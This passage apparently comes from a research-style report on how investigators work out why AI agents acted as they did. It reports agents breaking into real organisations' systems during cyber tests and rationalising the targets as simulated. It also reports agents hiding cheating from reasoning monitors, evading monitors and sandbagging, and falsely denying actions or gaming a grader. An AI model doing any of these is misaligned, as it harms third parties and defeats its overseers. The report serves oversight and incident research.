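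The retailer could get a better estimate by planting harmless instructions in the emails of test tickets, such as a request to look up one extra order. Among the runs in which the agent follows the instruction, the share whose reasoning mentions it would be the retailer's own value of $a$ for that kind of instruction. The retailer would need to be able to read the agent's reasoning.

### Training pressure on the text

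Training shapes the chain of thought along with everything else a model writes. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) summarizes how Korbak and colleagues think training could make the chain of thought less useful. If developers reward only correct answers, nothing keeps the text readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained this way, mixed languages in its reasoning. If developers reward the chain of thought itself, for example for looking clean or harmless, the model may learn to produce clean text regardless of what it does. Rewarding only the final answers for looking harmless could have a similar effect, because the same parameters produce the answers and the chain of thought.

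Baker and colleagues demonstrated the second problem. They used another model to read an agent's reasoning and penalized the agent when the text revealed cheating. Under strong pressure, the agent learned to cheat without revealing it. An agent that keeps cheating but stops writing about it gets the same score for its text as an agent that stops cheating, and it may get a higher score for the task.

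Training for more faithful text is difficult too. Mendi and Bent gave Qwen3-8B extra reward when its correct decisions depended on its reasoning. Before training, the content of the reasoning contributed the 12.6 percentage points described above. That contribution fell to 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points after three separate training runs. Mendi and Bent suggest that the reward had the same flaw as the simple truncation test, since a model could earn it by depending on the presence of reasoning, regardless of its content.

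### Summaries and final answers

Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can't read the raw chain of thought, and may have only a summary or the final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much a reader of the answer alone would miss. Young searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading one:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
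|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, used such words in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. The true gap may be smaller, because Young's keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to turn up by accident in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer. Still, an investigator who has only the agent's reply to the customer should expect to miss many influences that the reasoning would have shown.

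A summary of the reasoning probably falls somewhere in between. It could keep the agent's main plan but omit a passing remark about an odd instruction in an email, and that remark may be the most important sentence for the investigation. The summary also had no effect on the export, because a different model wrote it from the agent's text. Editing the summary and rerunning the agent would therefore show nothing about what the agent had relied on.

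### GPT-6 Astra and computation outside the text

The argument that hard tasks force a model to reason in text depends on the model having a fixed series of layers. In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, news reports described a design that weakens the argument. According to Fortune (2026), part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer. A looped model passes its internal values through the same group of layers several times before it produces the next word, so it can carry out more steps that depend on earlier ones without writing anything.

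According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. He indicated in a reply, discussed in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, that Astra can take not many more dependent steps without writing than GPT-4, a 2023 model. The machine-learning writer Raschka argues that looping doesn't by itself hide a chain of thought. It lets a model do more between words, but so does making the model larger.

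Limiting the number of loops may not be enough in some designs. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes looped models in which early loops can read results stored by late loops for previous words. Reasoning could then continue from word to word without passing through the text, and the words could be filler.

Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and is better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast reports that Sol scored 16.1 percent on this control and Astra scored 60.9 percent. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage.

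OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. That is encouraging, but some of the drop could reflect less revealing chains of thought if the monitor relied partly on them.

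Pachocki expects the problem to continue for reasons unrelated to architecture, and described chain-of-thought monitoring as fragile and "trending in a negative direction" in a post quoted by Reece (2026) in *Astra*. One likely reason, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, is that Astra is much better than Sol at completing tasks without any chain of thought, so fewer tasks are hard enough to force it to write out its reasoning.

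Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how many dependent steps a model can take without writing anything, and Redwood Research wants AI companies to publish such information. For the retailer, a low figure would mean that an elaborate plan behind the export should have left some trace in the text, but it would not rule out a simple motive that the agent never wrote down.

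## Questioning and replaying an agent after an incident

After an incident, an investigator can read anything the agent wrote before it acted, ask the agent why it acted, or run it again from the same point with something changed. Questioning is easier than rerunning, but it produces only the agent's own account, and even honest people are often wrong about the causes of their own behavior.

### What people and models can report about themselves

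In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them. In one, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

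Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the reasons for their own behavior as an outsider would, from common ideas about why people do things. In several studies, observers who had only read about the situation named much the same influences as the participants did. In such cases, a participant's explanation may be right, but it adds little to what an observer could have guessed.

People will even explain choices they did not make. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many who missed a swap gave reasons for choosing the face they had been handed, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations confabulation.

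A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It gave the right answer and said it had carried the one. Its activations showed a different method, in which one part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The explanation described how people add, which the model could have learned from its training text.

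Models do have some access to information about themselves. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained a Llama model to predict its own responses, and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, to predict Llama's responses using the same records of Llama's behavior. Llama was right about 48 percent of the time and GPT-4o about 32 percent, so Llama seems to have used information about itself that the records did not contain. The result held only on simple tasks.

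Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested a more direct kind of access in 2025 by inserting the activation pattern for a known concept into a model and asking whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed about 20 percent of the time and almost never reported a thought when Lindsey had inserted nothing. Lindsey also put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also inserted the pattern for that word earlier, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it.

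An agent can also be wrong about what it did. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent falsely denied an action to its user that October. A transcript can expose a false denial because it records the action, but it contains no independent record of the agent's reason to check the agent's explanation against.

A model questioned about an incident has no memory of it beyond the text the investigator supplies. If that text is complete, the model recomputes much the same activations as in the original run, so whatever led to the action may still be there for the model to report. If the harness dropped or summarized the earlier reasoning, the model has to infer its reasons from what is left, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers did.

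### Inserting questions and editing the transcript

An investigator can question an agent about a past run by cutting the transcript at a chosen point, adding a message from a human and letting the model reply, which simulates an interruption. The original transcript is unchanged, so the investigator can ask the same question at hundreds of points, or in several ways at one point.

Resampling tests causes without relying on the agent's answers:

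1. Choose a point in the transcript, usually just before the action.
2. Change one item of evidence and leave everything else alone.
3. Run many continuations from both the original and the edited transcript.
4. Compare how often the agent takes the action.

If the agent acts in $k$ of $n$ runs from the original and $k'$ of $n'$ runs from the edited version, the estimated effect of the edit and its standard error are:

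$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{k'}{n'} - \frac{k}{n} = \hat{p}' - \hat{p}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{\hat{p}'(1-\hat{p}')}{n'}}$$

Suppose the retailer's agent exports the customer table in 40 of 50 runs from the original transcript for ticket 4471, and in 5 of 50 runs after the retailer deletes the hidden text from the email. The export rate falls by 70 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points, so the drop is far too large to be chance.

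*Thought Branches*, a 2025 paper by Uzay Macar, Paul Bogdan and colleagues, applied resampling to the reasons models state. In one scenario, an agent that could blackmail an executive learns that the company plans to replace it. Models that chose blackmail often wrote about preserving themselves, as if that were their motive, but the rate of blackmail changed little when the researchers resampled those sentences so that the model wrote something else.

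Macar and colleagues also found two problems with editing reasoning by hand. A researcher may write a sentence that the model would hardly ever write itself, and such edits had small and unstable effects. They preferred to resample until the model produced a sentence with the desired content. A model may also restate a deleted idea a few lines later. Statements of a plan came back especially often, but removing them had large effects once the researchers had resampled enough times to keep them out.

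Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used edited prompts in 2025 to investigate apparent resistance to shutdown. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had reported that some models disabled a shutdown script so they could finish a set of math problems, which many readers took as a sign of self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and saw the model trying to reconcile an instruction to finish the problems with an instruction to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to state that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

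A strong drive for self-preservation should have persisted after that edit, so confusion about priorities is the better explanation in this setup. A weak drive is still possible, because the new sentence was also a clearer order, and a model might obey a clear order even if that partly conflicts with another goal.

### Four incidents and a withdrawn explanation

Anthropic used both methods to investigate real break-ins by its Claude models. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), it disclosed that the models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

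All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

The models' reasoning often described real systems as part of a simulation, and in July Anthropic took this at face value. It wrote that "Claude believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation" and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

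It withdrew that explanation six weeks later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models' reasoning was biased toward calling the internet simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. The company acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The assessment also adds a fourth incident, which the July search had missed:

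| Model | What happened | What its reasoning said about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it | Simulated |
| Internal research model | It attacked systems near its assigned target and broke into one | Simulated, until near the end |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise |
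| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into a third party's machine | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the assigned task. It found no sign of any goal beyond that task and no attempt to hide evidence.

### Mythos 5's statements changed but its actions did not

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation, and seldom reconsidered. When automated security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

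Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognized that the system was real by showing each tool output from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly judged them that way in only three cases, about 1 percent of its actions. It described the outputs as simulated in 72 percent of cases and did not address whether the system was real in the other 27 percent.

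The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The copies were asked a direct question, while the original model was working on its task. The original model also had a legitimate reason for doubt because its prompt said there was no internet access, and the copies hadn't read that prompt.

That reason should have weakened as the run went on. Suppose the prompt made the odds 1,000 to 1 against a real connection, and each output was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one (both numbers are invented). Ten independent outputs would multiply the odds of a real connection by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, making the two possibilities about equally likely. The run lasted almost 1,900 actions. The outputs weren't independent, since one very thorough copy of the internet would explain them all, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in such a copy, even though its plan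 depended on the answer.

Anthropic also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88 percent of answers. That figure fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, although the evidence had not weakened.

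Mythos 5's answers also varied with who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers and in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not see. Anthropic calls the effect modest, but it makes it harder to treat the ordinary answers as a plain report of what the model had concluded.

When the model conceded a small chance of real harm, such as 10 percent, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, it took back the concession and said its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

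The most important result came from resampling after Anthropic added signs to the transcript that the systems were either real or simulated, at points before and during the decision to publish the package. At the later point, signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent. It acted outside its permitted environment in about 45 percent of runs whichever signs it saw.

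The stated belief appears to have had some effect. When Anthropic added a line saying that the system was live on the public internet and not an emulation, Mythos 5 no longer tried to publish the package by the original route in any run. In 22 percent of runs, it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have needed some possibility of a simulation to continue, though a slim one was enough.

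In Davidson's terms, the model's reason would combine a pro-attitude toward getting the flag with a belief that the target was simulated. The interrupted transcripts suggest that the pro-attitude partly produced the belief. If so, Anthropic left out the more important part in July when it quoted the belief as the explanation. Anthropic adds that the model's activations weakly suggest some doubts that it did not write down.

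### A lucky stop

The internal research model lost access to its assigned target when the target shut down automatically partway through the exercise. The model then used about 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) considering whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet. Later, after attacking strangers' systems, it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

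In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because its most recent model had stopped by itself. For the September assessment, Anthropic resampled the run from the moment of recognition and followed each continuation for up to ten actions. The model stopped in only 5.5 percent of the continuations.

A low rate over ten actions does not mean that the model would have continued forever. If it had the same independent 5.5 percent chance in every block of ten actions, the probability that it would stop within $m$ blocks would be:

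$$1 - 0.945^m$$

After 12 blocks, or 120 actions, this is about 49 percent. If the decisions depend on each other, for instance because a model that has continued once is more likely to continue again, most runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, the original transcript alone was misleading about what the model tends to do.

Whether the model stopped did depend on the evidence. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. A neutral opening sentence raised the stopping rate from 5.5 to 14 percent, so part of an insertion's effect can come from the interruption itself.

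The bias was easier to measure in this model because it had openly considered whether the system was real. Separate copies judged 66 percent of the evidence from that period to be signs of a real system, while the original model judged 31 percent that way in its reasoning. Here the original and the copies were addressing the same question, which removes one objection to the comparison for Mythos 5.

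In another replay, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model then gave up in every run within four turns of finding its target down. So the behavior came partly from the lack of an accepted way to abandon the task, and the model was not determined to attack other systems under all circumstances.

When an investigator pointed out that the model had explained away evidence that the internet was real, the model at least partly agreed in every answer and fully agreed in 60 percent. But admitting the bias did not necessarily lead the model to correct it. In another set of 300 answers, it said 225 times that it would not continue if it knew its target was real, but it continued in 210 of those, usually on the grounds that the target was simulated.

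### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the right machine. When it could not find the flag, it found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, then downloaded and altered that company's user data. In its reasoning, it described the site and its users as real, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't explain the attack.

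Opus 4.7's answers to questions inserted into the transcript pointed to a different explanation. The model said that the company was real in 89 percent of answers, and that it was authorized to access the system in 75 percent. It tended to suggest that the organizers of the exercise had an arrangement with the company.

Anthropic then changed the evidence about realism and the evidence about permission separately:

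| Edit to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Attempted changes, scans or bypasses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| A registration record for a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| A banner on the site prohibiting access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are consistent with 48 runs of each version. If so, the banner reduced the runs with any action from 33 to 11, a much larger drop than chance would produce. The registration record reduced them only from 33 to 32, but with so few runs the standard error of the difference is nearly 10 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of realism.

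The answers and the replays agree better here than they do for Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 answered that it had permission, and removing the appearance of permission changed its behavior. But the model may not have formed a belief about permission during the attack, because an agent that never considered permission and simply obeyed any prohibition it came across would produce the same results. Opus 4.7's chain of thought supports this second explanation, since it mentioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5 percent of the replays.

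When the investigators asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it did not. The question was leading, and a model inclined to agree with its questioner might concede regardless of what it had thought before. That inclination can't explain the responses of Mythos 5, which more often became firmer under pressure.

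Anthropic has studied the early version of Opus 4.6 in less depth and has not resampled its run. That model broke its own target by accident and tried to end the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried to end the task seven more times later in the run. In 87 percent of its reasoning blocks it described its attacks as aimed at exercise infrastructure, and it never asked whether it had authorization. When Anthropic asked, it claimed authorization every time.

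### A monitor that believed the reasoning

An AI monitor can make the same mistake that Anthropic made in July. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which uses a model to check finished transcripts for sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it concluded from the chain of thought that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

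The opposite happened with the internal research model, which the monitor caught mainly because the model had noted the harm in its reasoning. So hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not be a good solution. An operator could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and have a person examine the cases where they disagree. An investigator could take a similar precaution by deciding what the tool calls and outputs show before reading the agent's account of them.

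### A second investigation of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

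In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it called the people involved "personas". AISI was more cautious about such statements than Anthropic had been. In August, it was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

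*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI then replayed the run. Long runs exceed what a model can read at once, so the harness periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

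With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary that told it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12 percent). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

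These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, in which one plain statement that the system was real stopped the original attack completely. Where the text was inserted may explain much of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, whereas AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work. In a separate test, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55 percent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40 percent when three turns did.

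AISI also found the gap between answers and actions in models other than Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues interpret Mythos 5's behavior as motivated reasoning, in which the model's goal of finishing a task influences its conclusions. They list 15 kinds of argument they consider clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent. People who use such assistants also have these files, so the file's likelihood ratio is about 1.

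They base their case for a motive on two observations. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for them. Every invalid argument also supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would permit the attack.

The one-sided errors may have another cause. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That habit would produce the same errors without any influence from the task. It would less easily explain why both investigations found that Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated more often as it went further into the task. But by then the transcript contained many earlier statements that everything was simulated, and a model may repeat those to stay consistent.

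Compaction removes much of that text, so it offers a rough test of the consistency explanation. In Anthropic's incident, the rate at which Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm fell to near zero after the first compaction, then rose to about 40 percent after the second. The explanation predicts the rise but not the earlier fall. This leaves strong evidence that the reasoning was biased, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

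Part of the cause may lie in the agent's training, and the agent could not have reported that. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It later trained another version with more of these exercises. In tests of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10 with 10 the most biased, that version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. Anthropic calls the omission a mistake but has not identified a single root cause.

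### Where replays can mislead

In a replay, another program has to supply the results of the agent's tool calls, because letting the agent attack real systems again would be indefensible. Both investigations used AI models to write these results, so an agent that notices this and says its surroundings are simulated is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it suspected a simulation too often. In 89 percent of runs on a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, the model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

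The starting point of a replay also affects the result. A replay that begins just before an attack includes all the steps that led up to it, and the model may continue partly because it has already gone so far. Starting earlier reduces this effect but requires more simulated results, and the new runs may never reach the decision under investigation.

A further problem with replaying one model's transcript with another is that the second model is reading steps and arguments it did not write. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed in every run, while Mythos 5 itself declined in about 23 percent. Opus 5 also acknowledged almost every time that the reasoning in the transcript was biased. Johansson's participants defended choices that they wrongly took for their own, and a model might be more or less willing to criticize reasoning that does not sound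 like its own.

Both teams also used AI graders to classify thousands of actions and answers, since people could check only some of them. A grader that counts every "probably" as an admission of real harm would overstate how often such admissions occur. If it makes the same mistakes with edited and unedited transcripts, much of the error cancels out when researchers compare the two. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in its comparisons than in any single percentage.

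Anthropic trained the models whose conduct it was explaining, so an outside check would be valuable. The company has given METR access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, for an independent investigation of all four incidents. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a different document and relies on that report alone.

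If the retailer replays ticket 4471 without the hidden text in the email, it should start from a point before the agent first read that email, because the agent's later notes may already contain the plan that the hidden text gave it. The retailer would also need the same version of the model and the raw chain of thought. Without the chain of thought, it could restart the agent from the beginning of the ticket but could not reproduce the moment just before the export.

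## Reading reasons from a model's internal states

The retailer's agent may have exported the table because it mistook the table for a test copy or expected a higher score, without writing either reason down. Its activations might still show the reason, and anyone with the model and the complete transcript can recompute them by running the transcript through the model again.

At each word, each layer of a model produces a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers have several tools for interpreting these lists. Linear probes test for one chosen piece of information, natural language autoencoders describe the list in prose, and the template lens scores single words.

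### Linear probes

A linear probe takes the activation $h$ from one layer at one word and returns the probability that some statement is true:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

To train the probe, a researcher collects activations from cases with known answers, and a computer adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probe's outputs match those answers as closely as possible. For ticket 4471, the researcher could run the agent on tables clearly marked as live data or test copies, train a probe to tell the two apart, and apply it to the activations from just before the export.

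Probes typically go wrong by detecting something that merely accompanies the right answer. If every test table in the training examples had "test" in its name, the probe might detect only that word. It could then return a confident result for ticket 4471 that was unrelated to what the agent took the table to be.

A linear probe can also miss information that the model has. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) used probes to predict a model's final answer from activations partway through its reasoning. Linear probes did little better than guessing, probably because the activation at a single word rarely contains the answer. An attention probe, which combines the activations at different words and learns which to weight most, was much more accurate.

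### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in text, so researchers don't have to choose in advance what to look for, as they do when training a probe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds an NLA from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer $V$ writes a few short paragraphs about an activation, and the reconstructor $R$ estimates the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

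Both copies first practice on summaries of ordinary text. Further training then reduces the average reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2\right]$$

If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction will usually lack it too, so the verbalizer learns to include it. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

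Nothing in this training directly rewards true descriptions, and NLAs typically err by confabulating. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. When NLA claims were checked against the text the model was reading, those about general themes were right more often than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighboring words. The checks covered only claims about the text because nobody has a verified record of what a model was thinking.

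NLAs have revealed possible reasons that a model did not state. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros, a kind of programming shorthand, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. The NLA described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's output contained no such reasoning. History D could have left similar traces in the agent's internal states.

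### The template lens

The template lens, or T-lens, builds a template for each word of interest by averaging the activations that came just before that word in a large collection of text. This requires no labeled examples. The T-lens then scores how closely a new activation resembles each template.

The scores are hard to interpret because they lack context. A high score for "perhaps" suggests that the agent was uncertain, but doesn't show what it was uncertain about. The retailer's agent might have been unsure whether the table was live, or only whether the export would finish in time.

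### Signs of doubt in Mythos 5

Anthropic applied the NLA and the T-lens to the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real internet while describing its surroundings as simulated. It also applied NLAs to answers that Mythos 5 and the internal research model gave to inserted questions.

| What Anthropic examined | Signal | How often it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Words in sentences that called the environment simulated | T-lens scores for words such as "probably" were elevated | 11.6%, against 8.2% in a matched control |
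| 234 actions that Mythos 5 described as simulated | NLA text indicated that something was real | 44 (19%) |
| 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless | Stable signs of rationalization in NLA text | 103 (4%) |
| 210 answers in which the research model said it would stop if the target were real, but continued | Stable signs of rationalization in NLA text | 10 (5%) |

In the first two results, the nearby text expressed no such doubt, so the tools were not just repeating that text. The T-lens difference is small, though, and Mythos 5 could have been unsure about many things besides the internet.

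The NLA result is more specific, but "real" is ambiguous. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described the page as real. That might mean the page was not part of a simulation, or only that the checkout had loaded instead of an error message. The second reading is harder to apply to another description from the run, in which the NLA called the network real. Anthropic gives no control figure for the 19 percent, so it is unclear how often an NLA would call things real in a fully simulated run.

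For the answers, Anthropic counted a sign of rationalization as stable if it appeared at 10 or more tokens in at least three of five NLA passes. In some descriptions, the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the NLA may simply have been describing the text, since Mythos 5 was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated and would probably have gone on with its task afterwards.

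Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a similar problem when they used NLAs to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. As a control, they examined 50 ordinary coding conversations. The method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

Anthropic also checked answers in which the research model accepted that its targets were real and chose to stop, and found no reliable sign of rationalization. That helps to rule out random false alarms, but not the benign reading, because an answer that ends in stopping contains no argument for going on. The comparison may also have been small, because the research model seems to have stopped in only 15 of the 225 answers in which it said it would. If those were the comparison group and the true rate were the same 10 in 210, the chance of finding no signs at all would be:

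$$\left(1 - \tfrac{10}{210}\right)^{15} \approx 0.48$$

A better control would be a model that makes the same argument in a genuine simulation, where the argument is correct. If justifications appeared just as often in the NLA's descriptions of that case, the benign reading would be the more likely one.

Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 results "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It regards agreement between the NLA and the T-lens as meaningful evidence that the activations encoded a concept. But it trusts the model's chain of thought and answers to questions more, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience should reduce misreadings, but it doesn't make the text more truthful.

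### Answers decoded before the model writes them

The evidence that activations can run ahead of the text is stronger for multiple-choice questions. Boppana and colleagues stopped two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, at many points in their reasoning and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

- An attention probe predicted it from the activations.
- The model had to answer immediately, without finishing its reasoning.
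- Another model read the reasoning so far and judged which answer, if any, it had reached.

On general-knowledge questions, the first two methods were accurate almost from the start, while the reader could not identify the answer until later. Boppana and colleagues call this reasoning performative because the model keeps writing as if it had not yet reached an answer. On graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the three methods was much closer at the start and improved at more similar rates.

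To measure this, they compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A difference of 0 means the text reveals the answer at the same rate as the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on general knowledge and only 0.012 on science. For GPT-OSS-120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning lagged behind its activations on the difficult science questions as well.

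Some of the text did reflect what was happening inside the model. Models backtracked or wrote that they had just realized something almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected large changes.

Whether to export is a fairly simple choice, so the retailer's agent may have made it before writing most of its reasoning. A probe that showed this would cast doubt on the reasons the agent wrote. But it would not reveal the true reason, because this kind of probe only predicts what a model will choose.

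### Beliefs, preferences and moves in a grid world

Davidson explains an action by a belief together with a desire. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to recover both from an agent and compare them with what it did. The agent, a small OpenAI model called GPT-OSS-20B, moved around a nine-by-nine grid, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, it received a text map of the whole grid and a note on whether it had the key, then wrote some reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers analyzed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

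They trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and from the end of the reasoning. (The probe for position was a small neural network, not a linear probe.) To estimate the agent's preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from choices. It gives each possible situation a value, chosen so that the moves the agent actually made become as likely as possible. The table shows the accuracy on situations held out from training:

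| What the researchers predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent had the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door was open | 100% | 88.6% |
| The agent's exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Its position to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |
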